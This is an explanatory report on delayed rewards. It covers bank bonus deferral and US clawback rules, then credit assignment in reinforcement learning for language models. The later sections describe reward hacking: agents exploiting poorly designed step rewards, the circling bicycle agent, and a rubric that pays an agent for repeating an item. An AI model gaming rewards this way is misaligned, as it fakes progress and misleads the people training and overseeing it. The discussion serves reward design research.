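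The most useful part of the PRA's case is its evidence on how long after a decision a bad outcome is discovered. In recent years, 70% of bad outcomes had come to light within four years, but fewer than half within three. This is a good argument against the three-year minimum that one respondent had proposed, but a weaker one for stopping at four, because problems were still surfacing quickly at that point and 30% took longer. The figures also leave out problems that nobody has found yet.

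Instalments make the change larger than it looks. Suppose a senior manager receives a £1 million bonus. Under the old rules, the bank had to defer 60% of it, or £600,000. It must now defer £468,000, which is 40% of the first £660,000 plus 60% of the rest. The table assumes equal yearly instalments, paid as early as the rules allow, and ignores the period when bankers must hold some of their shares.

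| For a £1 million bonus | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Amount deferred | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| Instalments | Years 3 to 7 | Years 1 to 4 |
| Duration of the whole bonus | 3.0 years | 1.2 years |
| Still unvested after three and a half years | £480,000 | £117,000 |
| Expected loss if the bonus rewarded a bad decision | £444,000 | £176,000 |
| The same, to a banker who discounts at 20% a year | £175,000 | £100,000 |

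The last two rows assume that the bank cancels all unvested pay when it discovers the problem. The assumed chance of discovery is 10% by the end of year one, rising to 25%, 45%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 90% by the end of years two to seven. The figures for years three and four fit the PRA's analysis, and the others are invented.

If a problem were discovered after three and a half years, the four-year rule would count as a success, even though the banker had already received three of the four instalments. On these numbers, the new rules reduce a patient banker's expected penalty by about 60%.

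The PRA argues that other rules make up for this. Banks should freeze all of a person's unvested awards during an investigation, and they can cancel awards from years unrelated to the problem. The second safeguard is important for people who stay at the bank. A manager who receives £1 million every year always has several years' awards unvested, so just after each annual award the bank could cancel about £1.2 million, even if the bad decision was six years old. Under the old rules it could have cancelled £3 million.

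It is too early to know whether the new deferral rules have made bankers less careful. If problems surface at the pace the PRA found, fewer than half of the problems caused by decisions in 2026 will be known by the end of 2028. Pay data will arrive sooner but be hard to interpret, because banks could apply the new rules to awards for 2025, when they were still adjusting to the end of the bonus cap.

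### Impatience, buyouts and departures

People value late pay less, which weakens deferral as a deterrent. In the table, discounting at 20% a year cuts the expected penalty under the old rules from £444,000 to £175,000. The old rules still deter bad decisions more, so impatience alone doesn't make the shorter delay more effective.

Impatience makes a longer delay more expensive for the bank. To the same banker, the £1 million bonus was worth about £650,000 under the old rules and is worth about £835,000 under the new ones, so a bank would have had to promise nearly 30% more under the old rules to make an equally attractive offer. The 20% rate is invented, but banks' responses to the PRA suggest that bankers do dislike waiting. Several banks welcomed the end of the extra holding period on deferred shares because it would make bonuses more attractive.

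Paying interest or dividends on deferred awards reduces this cost by compensating the banker for waiting. The settlement date stays the same, and the bank can still cancel the award. The PRA now allows banks to pay both interest and dividends on deferred shares.

Buyouts are a more direct way around deferral. Bankers who resign often forfeit their unvested awards, so a rival that wants to hire them may offer replacement awards. Suppose a trader leaves with £468,000 unvested and the new bank grants an award of the same value. If the trader's old positions collapse a year later, the old bank has no unvested award left to cancel, and the new bank has little reason to punish the trader for losses it didn't suffer. A trader who suspects that their positions will lose money therefore has a reason to look for another job.

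Regulators can close this gap by requiring that the new employer be able to cancel the award if the old employer later finds wrongdoing. British rules on buyouts aim to do this, but they work only if the old bank investigates someone who has left and the new bank acts on the findings. The *PS21/25* changes also exempted small firms from the Financial Conduct Authority's buyout rules, as the PRA's rules already did.

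Even without buyouts, people may leave before the results of their decisions are known. De Angelis and colleagues cite a model by Acharya and others in which strong competition for staff lets bankers change jobs before the risks they took become visible, making it harder for banks to tell skill from luck.

Vesting dates seem to prompt departures. Edmans, Fang and Huang cite two studies that found chief executives were more likely to leave when their equity vested. Deferral can keep someone in the job until the last instalment, but a successor has to deal with anything that goes wrong later.

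A company could avoid this by letting shares vest on their original dates after the executive has left. The US Council of Institutional Investors suggested in 2019 that awards might start vesting after five years and finish after ten, even if the executive had left by then. This would remove the reward for leaving early, but it would also tie a former executive's pay to other people's decisions. Companies rarely did this when Edmans, Fang and Lewellen collected their data, in which fewer than 1% of awards vested only after the chief executive had retired.

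## Does the threat of taking pay back change conduct?

Companies that can take back executives' pay after correcting their accounts seem to misstate those accounts less often. In the most detailed study, though, many of their managers kept profits up by cutting research and other spending, which the threat doesn't deter because such cuts can't trigger a recovery. Since 2023, US stock exchanges have required nearly all listed companies to have a clawback policy, and early evidence suggests that companies responded by taking more care over their accounts.

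### Reopening a settled reward

An ordinary bonus is final once the company has calculated it. A clawback lets the company reduce the bonus after paying it, until the look-back period ends. This lengthens the settlement delay without delaying payment, so an impatient executive minds it less than deferral. But to enforce a clawback, the company has to recover money the executive may already have spent, whereas it can simply withhold deferred pay.

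The size of the threat is

expected penalty = p × e × A

where p is the chance that someone discovers the problem within the look-back period, e is the chance that the company then recovers the money, and A is the amount it can reclaim.

Suppose false accounts raise an executive's bonus from $1 million to $1.4 million. The numbers in the table are invented, although a 45% chance that the false accounts are discovered within three years fits what the PRA found about bad outcomes at British banks.

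| Look-back period | Amount the company can reclaim | Chance of discovery in time | Chance of recovery | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | The extra $400,000 | 45% | 80% | $144,000 |
| 7 years | The extra $400,000 | 90% | 80% | $288,000 |
| 3 years | The whole $1.4 million | 45% | 80% | $504,000 |
| 7 years | The whole $1.4 million | 90% | 5% | $63,000 |

The false accounts are worth $400,000 to the executive, so only the third penalty outweighs the gain. Reclaiming just the extra money cannot leave the executive worse off, because even if discovery and recovery were both certain, the executive would give back exactly what the false accounts had brought in. The last row shows that a severe rule with a long look-back achieves little if companies hardly ever enforce it.

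Executives who falsify accounts also risk dismissal, lawsuits and prison. A clawback adds to those risks, so it may deter some people even when the expected penalty is smaller than the gain.

### The American rule

Congress ordered a compulsory clawback in 2010, after the financial crisis. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, took 12 years to finish the rule. The exchanges' requirements took effect on 2 October 2023, and companies had until 1 December to adopt a policy, according to Mondaq's *Navigating the application of a clawback policy to restatements and recovery periods*.

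The SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2022) sets out Rule 10D-1, which applies when a company issues a restatement, correcting accounts it has already published. The company must recover the difference between what its executives were paid and what they would have earned on the correct figures. The rule covers all current and former executive officers, but only incentive pay that depended on the company's financial results.

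The look-back period is the three completed financial years before the date when the company has to restate its accounts. A company whose financial year ends in December can reclaim bonuses for 2023 if it discovers in 2026 that it must restate, but not if it discovers this in 2027.

Under the new rule, even an executive who knew nothing about the error must return the money, because the SEC treats it as pay the executive never earned. A 2002 law applied only to chief executives and finance chiefs, and only when misconduct had led to the restatement. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management after Voluntary Adoption of Compensation*, write that the SEC rarely enforced that law, probably because it had limited resources and misconduct was hard to prove. Critics of the new rule thought it unfair to take money from people who had done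 nothing wrong, but the rule gives every executive a reason to prevent honest mistakes as well as fraud.

The SEC also made the trigger harder to avoid by covering both "Big R" restatements, which correct errors large enough to make the old accounts unreliable, and "little r" restatements, which correct smaller errors that would matter if the company left them alone or fixed them all in the current year. Cooley's *SEC Adopts Long-Awaited Final Clawback Rule* (2022) quotes SEC commissioner Lizárraga on evidence that managers may try to pass off the first kind as the second. The rule also leaves boards little choice about enforcement. Marsh's *Perils broaden as SEC finalizes clawback rules* explains that a company may forgo recovery only in limited circumstances, such as when it would cost more than it would bring in.

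British banks can reclaim bonuses on wider grounds. Rules the PRA introduced in 2015 required banks to be able to reclaim bonuses for at least seven years after awarding them, and later changes extended this to ten years for senior managers under investigation. A bank could act on reasonable evidence of misbehaviour or serious error, or after a major failure of risk management in the person's part of the business. It did not need to restate its accounts first, and it could reclaim a bonus even if the figures behind it were accurate.

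The wider trigger matters because a lot of harmful conduct leaves a bank's financial statements correct. At Wells Fargo, an American bank, staff opened thousands of accounts without customers' consent, and the board later recovered pay from the former chief executive, John Stumpf. Opening such accounts need not make published profits wrong, so a clawback that depends on a restatement could miss it. But the British approach requires the bank to judge how much responsibility each person bears, which gives that person more to dispute. The British rules give banks longer to find misconduct and allow a larger penalty, while the American rule probably makes recovery more likely once it is triggered.

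### How often do companies take pay back?

Gabrielsen and Peterson (2020) found thousands of restatements between 2004 and 2019, before the American rule, but almost no clawbacks. Companies were more likely to recover pay when the restatement was severe, when someone had alleged misconduct, or when the company already had a clawback policy.

Recoveries are still rare. Companies must now tick one box on their annual reports if they have corrected an error in past accounts, and another if the correction required them to check whether executives had been overpaid. Olga Usvyatsky, who writes the newsletter *Deep Quarry*, counts the ticked boxes and the recoveries that follow. Her figures for 2024 and 2025 are in the National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026), and those for the first half of 2026 are in Ervine's *Clawbacks* (2026).

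| Companies that reported | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting an error in past accounts | 289 | 235 | 142 |
| Checking whether executives owed money | 53 | 90 | 57 |
| Taking pay back | 2 | 8 | 4 |

That makes 14 recoveries from 200 checks, or 7%. Another four companies had not finished checking when they filed their reports in the first half of 2026.

The low rate doesn't prove that boards are ignoring the rule. An error may have had no effect on anyone's bonus, or the executives may not have earned one. In 2024 the rule covered only pay received since the previous October, so many of the errors corrected that year concerned periods before it applied. By 2026 it covered three full years of bonuses at companies whose financial year ends in December. Yet recoveries were no more common in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025, when there were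 six.

The amounts companies recover can also be small. The University of Colorado Boulder's *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting—not executive pay* (2025) reports that the retailer Macy's recovered $600,000 in bonuses after misclassifying more than $150 million of delivery expenses over three years.

A low number of recoveries could also mean that the threat works, since a company that avoids serious errors has no pay to take back. The count alone doesn't show whether the threat deterred errors or enforcement was weak.

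Clawback disclosures may become harder to compare over time. In November 2026, the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) proposed changing what companies disclose about executive pay, including clawbacks. It does not list Rule 10D-1 among the rules to be amended, and Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) notes that the existing disclosure requirements remain in force for now.

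### Companies that chose clawbacks

Many companies adopted clawbacks long before they had to. Among non-financial companies in the Russell 3000, an index that covers most of the American stock market by value, the number with a clawback rose from 19 in 2005 to 444 in 2009.

In an earlier study, Chan and colleagues found that companies misstated their accounts less often after adopting a clawback. Investors also reacted more strongly to the companies' reported earnings, which suggests they trusted the figures more, and auditors charged less. DeHaan, Hodge and Shevlin found similar results for misstatements and investor reactions.

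Researchers usually learn of a misstatement when a company restates its accounts, which also triggers the clawback. As the economist David Denis pointed out, executives who would lose money after a restatement have a reason to avoid one. Auditors may also find fewer errors if they do less work at companies with clawbacks. Either effect could reduce the number of restatements without making the accounts more accurate.

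Between 2005 and 2014, Russell 3000 companies that adopted clawbacks later took less risk in their investments and borrowing, especially if they were small or used one of the four largest audit firms. Whether this is good depends on which risks they gave up. One sign of lower risk was lower research spending, which a manager who cares only about this year's profit would also cut.

The companies that chose clawbacks also differed from those that didn't. Chan and colleagues report that the median adopter was worth more than three times as much as the median company without a clawback. Adopters had more independent boards and an average return on assets of 3.7%, compared with 1.2% for the others. After allowing for such differences, companies with a past restatement were more likely to adopt clawbacks.

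This makes a simple comparison misleading. After an embarrassing restatement, a board may adopt a clawback, replace the finance chief and improve its checks on the accounts, all in the same year. The company's accounts would probably get better even if the clawback did nothing. Serious errors are also rare, so a company that has just had one is likely to do better over the next few years anyway.

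### From accounting tricks to real cuts

A manager can raise this year's profit by changing the accounts or by changing the business. Profit depends partly on accruals, which are adjustments for income and costs that the company records before or after the cash moves. Many rely on estimates, such as the cost of future warranty claims. A manager who is $10 million short of a profit target could lower that estimate by $10 million, but if auditors later reject the new figure, the company may have to restate its accounts and reclaim bonuses. Cancelling $10 million of research would also add $10 million to this year's profit before tax, but the accounts would be correct, so the company would have nothing to restate.

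Chan and colleagues tested whether clawbacks push managers from the first method to the second. They matched 236 companies that adopted clawbacks with 236 similar companies that did not, and compared how each group changed between 2000 and 2009. For each industry and year, they estimated normal levels of accruals, spending and cash flow, and treated departures from those levels as signs of manipulation. Departures can also have innocent causes, but these should affect both groups.

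In years when unusual accruals raised profit, the boost shrank after adoption by 2.0% of the company's assets, relative to the matched companies. At the same time, spending on research, advertising and overheads fell by 2.4% of assets compared with what the researchers expected. Cash flow from operations fell by 1.4%, which can happen when a company offers discounts or easy credit to bring sales forward. Companies showed no sign of overproducing goods to make each one look cheaper to make.

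Of the companies that adopted clawbacks, 58% shifted their manipulation from accounting adjustments to real business decisions, compared with 30% of the matched companies. Estimated total manipulation rose by 2.6% of assets, but the increase was significant only at the 10% level. It was not significant after controlling for how executives were paid, or in an analysis of only the years with signs of manipulation. The safest conclusion is that clawbacks changed the kind of manipulation without reducing the total.

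The shift was concentrated in companies under pressure to deliver quick results, where investors expected fast growth and where many of the large shareholders traded frequently. Companies with less of either showed no significant change, so a clawback doesn't always lead managers to cut useful spending. It seems to do so when they still badly need to hit a target but have lost the easiest way to hit it.

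Some cuts might have been sensible, so the researchers also looked at later performance. Adopters that made greater use of real decisions saw their return on assets rise by 1.9 percentage points in the year of adoption, relative to other companies in the study, but the gain had disappeared three years later. Their share prices also did well at first and then fell back. This looks like the borrowing from next year in Stein's model, although profits that are unusually high in one year often fall afterwards for other reasons.

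Matching could not remove every difference between the two groups. A board might have adopted a clawback because it already suspected its managers of chasing short-term targets. The researchers calculated that, to overturn the gap between 58% and 30%, a hidden factor would need to make one company's odds of adopting a clawback more than four times those of its match. A minor hidden difference therefore probably doesn't explain the gap, though a major one could.

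Biddle, in *Incentives and Corporate Decisions*, summarises later research with Chan and another colleague that supports the same conclusion. After adopting clawbacks, companies kept total investment about the same but shifted spending from research to projects that reduced short-term profits less, such as buildings and equipment. American accounting rules generally count research as a cost straight away but spread the cost of a machine over its life. Moving $10 million from research to machinery that lasts ten years therefore adds about $9 million to this year's profit before tax. This shift was greatest at companies where executives' pay depended heavily on performance.

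A stronger clawback might even create manipulation where there was none. *Clawbacks and Earnings Management* shows this can happen in a model where the manager may distort an early report through accounting or real business decisions. In practice, it could happen if a clawback makes reported profits more believable, since investors may then react to them more strongly and boards may base more pay on them. A manager would then gain more from raising those profits by any method the clawback doesn't cover.

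### After clawbacks became compulsory

A compulsory rule gives researchers a better test, because it forces companies that had avoided clawbacks to adopt them. Dambra, Pawliczek and Schonberger used data from 2019 to 2024 to compare these companies with companies that already had a clawback (Richter, 2025, *Research suggests SEC rule to curb CEO pay improves financial reporting*).

The newly covered companies hired more accountants, paid higher audit fees and published their earnings sooner, according to the University of Colorado Boulder. The researchers did not find that boards raised executives' pay to make up for the risk of losing it or relied less on bonuses, both of which critics had predicted. Some companies tied their chief executives' pay to more performance measures.

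Audit fees rose when clawbacks became compulsory, but fell when companies adopted them voluntarily. Auditors may have seen a voluntary clawback as a sign that a board took its accounts seriously, and a compulsory one isn't evidence of that. The companies that waited for the law may also have had more work to do on their accounts.

This comparison still has weaknesses. The companies that already had clawbacks had adopted them voluntarily, so the two groups may have been changing in different ways before the rule. The new rule was also stricter than many voluntary policies, so it may have affected the comparison group too and made the effect look smaller than it was.

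Investors seem to have expected the rule to help. Bakke, Mahmudi and Virani (2025) found that share prices of companies without clawbacks rose by 0.6% relative to the market when the SEC proposed the rule in 2015. The gain was largest where managers had more power over the company, and companies that already had clawbacks showed no significant change. Dambra and colleagues found rises of about 1% to 2% around the SEC's main announcements. These price changes reflect investors' hopes. When the SEC first proposed the rule, nobody had yet changed how they ran a company because of it.

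There is less evidence on errors themselves. The number of companies reporting corrections fell by 31% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026, which is consistent with better accounting, but the 2024 figures may have been unusually high. In May 2024 the SEC sanctioned the audit firm BF Borgers, and its clients' new auditors then found old mistakes. Usvyatsky thinks this probably affected the 2024 figures. According to the National Law Review, those corrections came in the second half of 2024 and probably don't explain the whole decline from 2024 to 2025. Some companies may also have become more reluctant to restate. Schonberger points out that errors often take years to surface, so it is too soon to know how much the rule has reduced misreporting.

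Better accounting would help, but it can't stop a chief executive from cancelling a useful research project and reporting the saving accurately. To deter that, a board needs to offer pay that loses value when the missing research starts to hurt the company, such as shares the executive can't sell for several years.

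## Why is a late reward hard to learn from, and do step-by-step rewards help?

A single reward at the end of a long task shows whether the attempt worked, but not which actions made it work. Training can still identify those actions by comparing many attempts, but the model learns almost nothing while success is rare. Rewarding individual steps can speed up learning, and in 2026 it raised success rates on several long agent tasks. But a step reward is only a proxy for success, and if it is badly designed, the model can learn to earn it without making progress on the task.

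An executive whose shares fall in year five can think back over which decision caused the fall. The usual methods for training AI models instead adjust probabilities by a simple formula, which treats every action in an attempt alike unless the developer supplies more information.

### One reward for every action

Policy-gradient training, the usual way to train language models by reward, lets the model attempt a task and then makes its actions more or less likely. For each action, the change to the model is proportional to

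A × ∇ log π(action | situation).

Here π is the probability the model gave to the action, and ∇ log π is the direction to adjust the model to make that action more likely. The advantage, A, measures how much better things went than expected. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

A popular method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times. If the only reward comes at the end, every action in an attempt gets the same advantage:

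A = (this attempt's reward − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation.

Suppose one attempt in a group of eight succeeds and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. Training then makes every action in the successful attempt more likely, including wrong turns the agent had to undo, and every action in the failures less likely, including the good ones.

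Over many attempts these mistakes average out, because useful actions turn up more often in successes. The averaging is slow when an action has a small effect on the result. If an early check raises the chance of success from 10% to 12%, the difference takes about 2,000 attempts with the check and 2,000 without it to reach two standard errors.

Discounting makes distant rewards weaker still. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its weight, and one 1,000 steps away keeps 0.004%. A developer can avoid this by setting the factor to 1, but each action's signal still includes random variation from all the others. *Breaking the Long Horizon* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) calculates this effect for a document whose total score is the sum of its sections' scores. With ten sections, the variance of the total is ten times that of one section's score if the scores are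 independent, and 100 times if they rise and fall together.

Rare success causes a more basic problem. If 1% of attempts succeed, a group of eight contains at least one success only 7.7% of the time (1 − 0.99⁸). In the other groups every attempt scores 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing. The agent has to make about 100 attempts for each group it can learn from.

Real training can start nearly this badly. In *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a small language model failed 96.5% of its attempts at several long tasks. In 85.6% of the groups of attempts at the same task, every attempt failed. If each group had eight attempts, as in the paper's main experiments, and successes were spread evenly over tasks, only about 75% of groups would have had no success. The successes probably clustered on the easier tasks, leaving the harder ones with no signal.

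Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* that, in a simplified model of planning, the basic policy-gradient method amounts to imitating the language model's own correct attempts if success earns 1, failure earns 0 and nothing else affects training. The method can still beat imitation of a fixed set of examples, because the model keeps producing new attempts as it improves. But they also found that the variety of the model's answers shrinks during training, even after it solves every training problem. A model that always tries the same route is unlikely to find a better one. Their main experiments used a tiny network finding paths through a graph, so they don't show how large this effect is in big models.

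### Where step rewards come from

The most direct way to get step-by-step rewards is to have a person mark the steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) showed annotators a school mathematics problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to find the first major mistake. Every step before it counted as correct and every later one as incorrect. The researchers removed about 20% of the data, mostly because annotators disagreed or the problem was ambiguous, which left 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

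People can't mark millions of attempts during training, so researchers use the labels to train a process reward model, a second model that predicts whether each step is correct. Its predictions serve as the step rewards.

Rollouts replace the annotators with computing power. A model starts from a partial solution and completes it many times. If 6 of 20 completions reach the right answer, the estimated chance of success from that point is 30%. Nobody has to define a good step, but at 20 completions per step, labelling one 50-step attempt takes 1,000 completions. The developer also has to be able to restart the task from the middle, which isn't possible with real events whose results arrive days later.

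The way the developer turns these estimates into rewards matters. Suppose an agent can take an easy route or a hard one. On the easy route, every way of finishing works 70% of the time. The hard route has three ways of finishing, one that always works and two that never do. The model that generates the rollouts chooses at random.

| | Easy route | Hard route with the right finish |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of success | 0.70 | 1.00 |
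| Estimate after step one | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Estimate after step two | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Total if each step earns the estimate | 1.40 | 1.33 |
| Total if each step earns the change in the estimate | 0.18 | 0.48 |

The estimated chance of success at the start is 0.52, halfway between the values for the two routes. Rewarding the agent with the estimate at each step makes the easy route look better, because the agent collects reward twice for being in a position with a high estimate. Rewarding the change in the estimate puts the hard route ahead by 0.30, which equals the difference between the routes' true chances of success.

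In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove a general version of this. If a developer rewards each action by how much it improves on the expected result of a reference policy, the best policy stays the same whichever reference policy the developer picks. If the developer instead uses the expected result itself, called the Q-value, as the reward, the agent may settle on a policy that falls short of the best by at least a third of the maximum reward. They note that language model developers widely use this second method.

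Potential-based shaping extends the safe method to any measure of progress, including a rough guess. The designer gives each situation s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the ordinary reward r:

new reward = r + γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation).

Over a whole attempt of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

γᵀΦ(final situation) − Φ(starting situation),

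because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of every attempt, only the starting potential remains, and the agent can't affect that. All policies lose the same amount, so the best one is still the best. A useful action now earns something at once, which can speed up learning a great deal if the potential is a good guide.

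In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for moving towards a goal but didn't penalize it for moving away, so it rode in circles. The minus sign in potential-based shaping is meant to prevent this. With it, the agent would have lost about as much reward by riding away from the goal as it gained by riding back.

### What the early experiments found

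Uesato and colleagues made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision for language models. Rewarding only final answers led to final-answer error rates almost as low as training on human-written solutions did, at 23.5% and 22.3% respectively. Those rates fell to 16.6% and 14.8% when a reward model helped to choose among answers.

The methods differed more in their reasoning. Among solutions with the right answer, 12.4% contained a wrong step when training used only final answers, compared with 3.8% for the best method that used step labels. These figures are rough because annotators often disagreed. Counting a step as wrong if any annotator objected raises them to 22.8% and 7.1%.

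The results also suggest that the type of reward wasn't the only factor. The model with the 12.4% rate had seen only a handful of worked examples. A model that first studied thousands of human-written solutions and then trained on final answers had a rate of 3.7%, as good as the best method with step labels. The lowest rate, 3.4%, came from a system that also started from human-written solutions and then learned from a reward model trained only on final answers.

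That reward model's scores for individual steps agreed better with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it had trained on. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers an explanation for models that reason before predicting whether a solution is right. If such a model predicts well, its reasoning must contain information about the steps, provided that it can't guess the outcome by some shortcut and that the steps largely determine the outcome. The second condition fails for tasks that involve a lot of luck or where wrong reasoning often gives the right answer.

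In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a much larger benefit on harder problems. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, they collected 800,000 human labels on 75,000 solutions. Their best process reward model picked a correct solution from many candidates for 78.2% of a set of competition-level mathematics problems. On 234 recent exam questions in mathematics and science, with 100 candidates each, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

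Those two reward models had trained on different data, so the researchers ran a controlled test in which the large process reward model labelled solutions for smaller ones. Step labels gave better results than outcome labels at every amount of data. Part of their benefit came from catching solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. When the large model gave stricter outcome labels that rejected such solutions, the gap narrowed but didn't close.

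This experiment tested how well reward models choose among finished solutions. It didn't use them to train the model that wrote the solutions. That would be a harder test, because a model trained to increase its reward tends to find the kinds of step that the reward model overrates. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* also cautioned that nobody knew how far the results would extend beyond mathematics.

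Later work moved away from large sets of human labels. Some researchers generated step labels from rollouts, while others went back to rewarding only outcomes. DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model mainly on rewards for final results. It reported in 2025 that it had tried process reward models without much success, and listed reward hacking among the problems.

### Is learning from outcomes harder in principle?

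R1 showed that outcome rewards can be enough in practice, and the main theorem in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* helps explain why. It covers learning from a fixed collection of past attempts, each with only a total reward. The learner looks for step rewards that add up to the recorded totals, then uses those step rewards to judge other policies. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the error in judging a policy is at most of order

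H^(3/2) × √(C/n),

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded attempts, and C measures how well the data cover the policy. If the policy takes some action in some situation five times as often as the recorded attempts did, C is at least 5.

Total rewards from many attempts can help a learner work out how much each part contributed, although a single total can't, since 10 could be 6 + 4 or 3 + 7. Many attempts pass through the same situation after starting differently. If the learner overrates the first half of one attempt and underrates the second half by the same amount, the errors cancel in that attempt's total. They stop cancelling when the same second half follows a different first half, so the learner can detect the mistake from the totals.

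By this formula, if a task becomes twice as long, at most eight times as many attempts are enough to guarantee the same accuracy. Theorists don't consider this a real disadvantage, because the number of attempts grows polynomially (as a power of the task's length) rather than doubling with each added step.

The coverage condition is hard to meet for language models. Suppose the data come from a policy that chose at random between two options at each of 20 steps, and are used to evaluate a policy that always takes the first option. If the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices, C is only 2. But a language model's situation includes everything it has written so far, so two attempts never share a situation after they diverge, and C becomes 2²⁰, about a million. The paper acknowledges that for text, its measure of coverage essentially reduces to coverage of whole attempts.

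The theorem also assumes that someone has already collected the data. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied agents that collect their own data by exploring. They found an efficient method for tasks where a single well-chosen set of data could cover every policy under consideration. But they also constructed a task of only two steps in which the number of attempts needed to learn from outcomes, compared with step rewards, grows exponentially as the reward function gets more complex.

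Even where the theorem applies, a difference that theorists ignore can matter to whoever pays for the data. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, estimates its size for a related problem, which is training a verifier to judge whether a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer. For a chain of n steps, Guo finds that outcome labels require more examples than step labels by a factor of about

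n / ln n.

The gap is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. It arises because different models can reach the same answers equally often while making their mistakes at different steps. A learner with step labels can see the weak step directly, while one with only final answers has to search for it. The gap would disappear if all these models reasoned in the same way.

This is compatible with the earlier theorem, which rules out only gaps that grow exponentially. At 20 steps, the theorem allows a factor of 20³ = 8,000, far more than 6.7. The two results also concern different tasks, choosing a policy and training a verifier.

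The size of Guo's gap is less certain than its direction. The theorem's two error bounds differ only by a factor of ln T / ln(T/n), where T is the number of examples and n is the number of steps. For 20 steps and 100,000 examples, that factor is about 1.35, so the ratio of 6.7 depends on the separate argument about finding the weak step. The experimental evidence is closer to the prediction. On mathematics problems averaging 14.3 steps, Guo measured a ratio of 4.8, while the formula gives 5.4, or about 4.1 after allowing for errors in the step labels.

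Whether needing a fifth as many labels is worthwhile depends on what each label costs. If checking a final answer costs almost nothing and an expert has to read all 14 steps, outcome labels are far cheaper even if five times as many are needed. Step labels become more worthwhile when an agent takes hours to produce each outcome.

### Step rewards for long agent tasks

Zhang and colleagues tried to make use of the failed attempts. People and a language model examined them and judged that 72.2% of the actions still contained useful information, such as a valid move or some progress on the task. An outcome reward makes no use of this information if every attempt in the group fails.

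A method called TRCA scores each action against a rubric, a checklist for the type of task. An action earns credit if it uncovers relevant evidence or completes something the task requires, and loses credit if the environment can't carry it out. A language model writes the rubrics before training starts, so no judge model has to read every step during training. TRCA also keeps the reward for finishing the task.

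The researchers tested TRCA on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table shows the share of tasks that the trained agents completed, for models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| | GRPO with outcome reward only | Best rival with step credit | TRCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | 77.9% | 91.7% | 92.0% |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion | 71.4% | 75.5% | 78.4% |
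| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 83.3% | 93.3% | 94.5% |
| WebShop, 7 billion | 75.0% | 80.3% | 83.8% |

Step credit clearly helped, but the rubrics themselves added much less, and the 0.3-point difference on ALFWorld is well within the variation between training runs. These results come from small models in simulated worlds. A stronger model that already succeeds in a third of its attempts would have at least one success in 96% of its groups of eight, so it would need step credit less.

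Developers can give rewards less often than after every action but more often than once per task. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) describes this range as a label every k steps, so a 100-step task with k = 10 gets about ten labels. Xu and colleagues used the paragraph as the unit when training models to write long reports. The model writes eight versions of the next paragraph, all continuing the same text. A grader scores each version on how well it fits the outline, follows from the earlier text and addresses the question, and training compares the eight with one another.

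Judging each paragraph separately raised a 32-billion-parameter model's overall benchmark score from 35.85 to 38.84, and it beat training on one score for the whole document. To check whether the benefit came only from less noise, the researchers also tried adding the paragraph scores into one total and sampling more attempts. That did worse than judging each paragraph separately, which suggests that giving credit to the right paragraph helps beyond reducing noise.

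The method has a drawback that may not show up in the scores. Each paragraph gets credit only for its own score, so the optimisation horizon is one paragraph long. A paragraph that defines a term used throughout the next three pages gets no credit for helping those pages. This matters less for a report with a fixed outline than for a program, where an early design decision can make all the later work harder.

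The same Gemini model graded both the paragraphs during training and the finished reports in the tests. A second grader ranked the methods in the same order, so it is less likely that the trained model had only learned how one grader scores. Chen and colleagues found this to be a wider risk in *The Horizon Gap*, their survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks. If the step signals in training and testing rest on the same idea of progress, a mistake in that idea will look like an improvement.

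### When the step reward is the thing the model games

TRCA's rubric has a weakness like the one in the bicycle experiment. Its basic reward gives credit for an item every time an action satisfies it. If a task has five items worth 0.2 each, an agent that satisfies each item once gets 1.0, but an agent that satisfies the same item ten times gets 2.0. Zhang and colleagues mention this risk but don't describe agents exploiting it.

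They therefore added a second reward, given only the first time an attempt satisfies an item, and gave it 80% of the weight. The repeating agent now earns 0.56 and the thorough one still earns 1.0. But an agent that could satisfy one item more than 21 times would again earn more than the thorough one, ignoring discounting and the reward for finishing. Dropping the repeatable reward entirely would prevent this, but it lowered the smaller model's success rate on ALFWorld from 92.0% to 88.3%.

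The second reward is a change in potential, but it lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping because the potential never returns to zero. An attempt that satisfies four items and then fails keeps its credit for all four. The method gives this partial credit by design, since early in training there is little else to reward. However, an agent could learn to prefer collecting items to taking a short route that skips some of them. A developer could reduce this risk by phasing out the rubric once successes become common.

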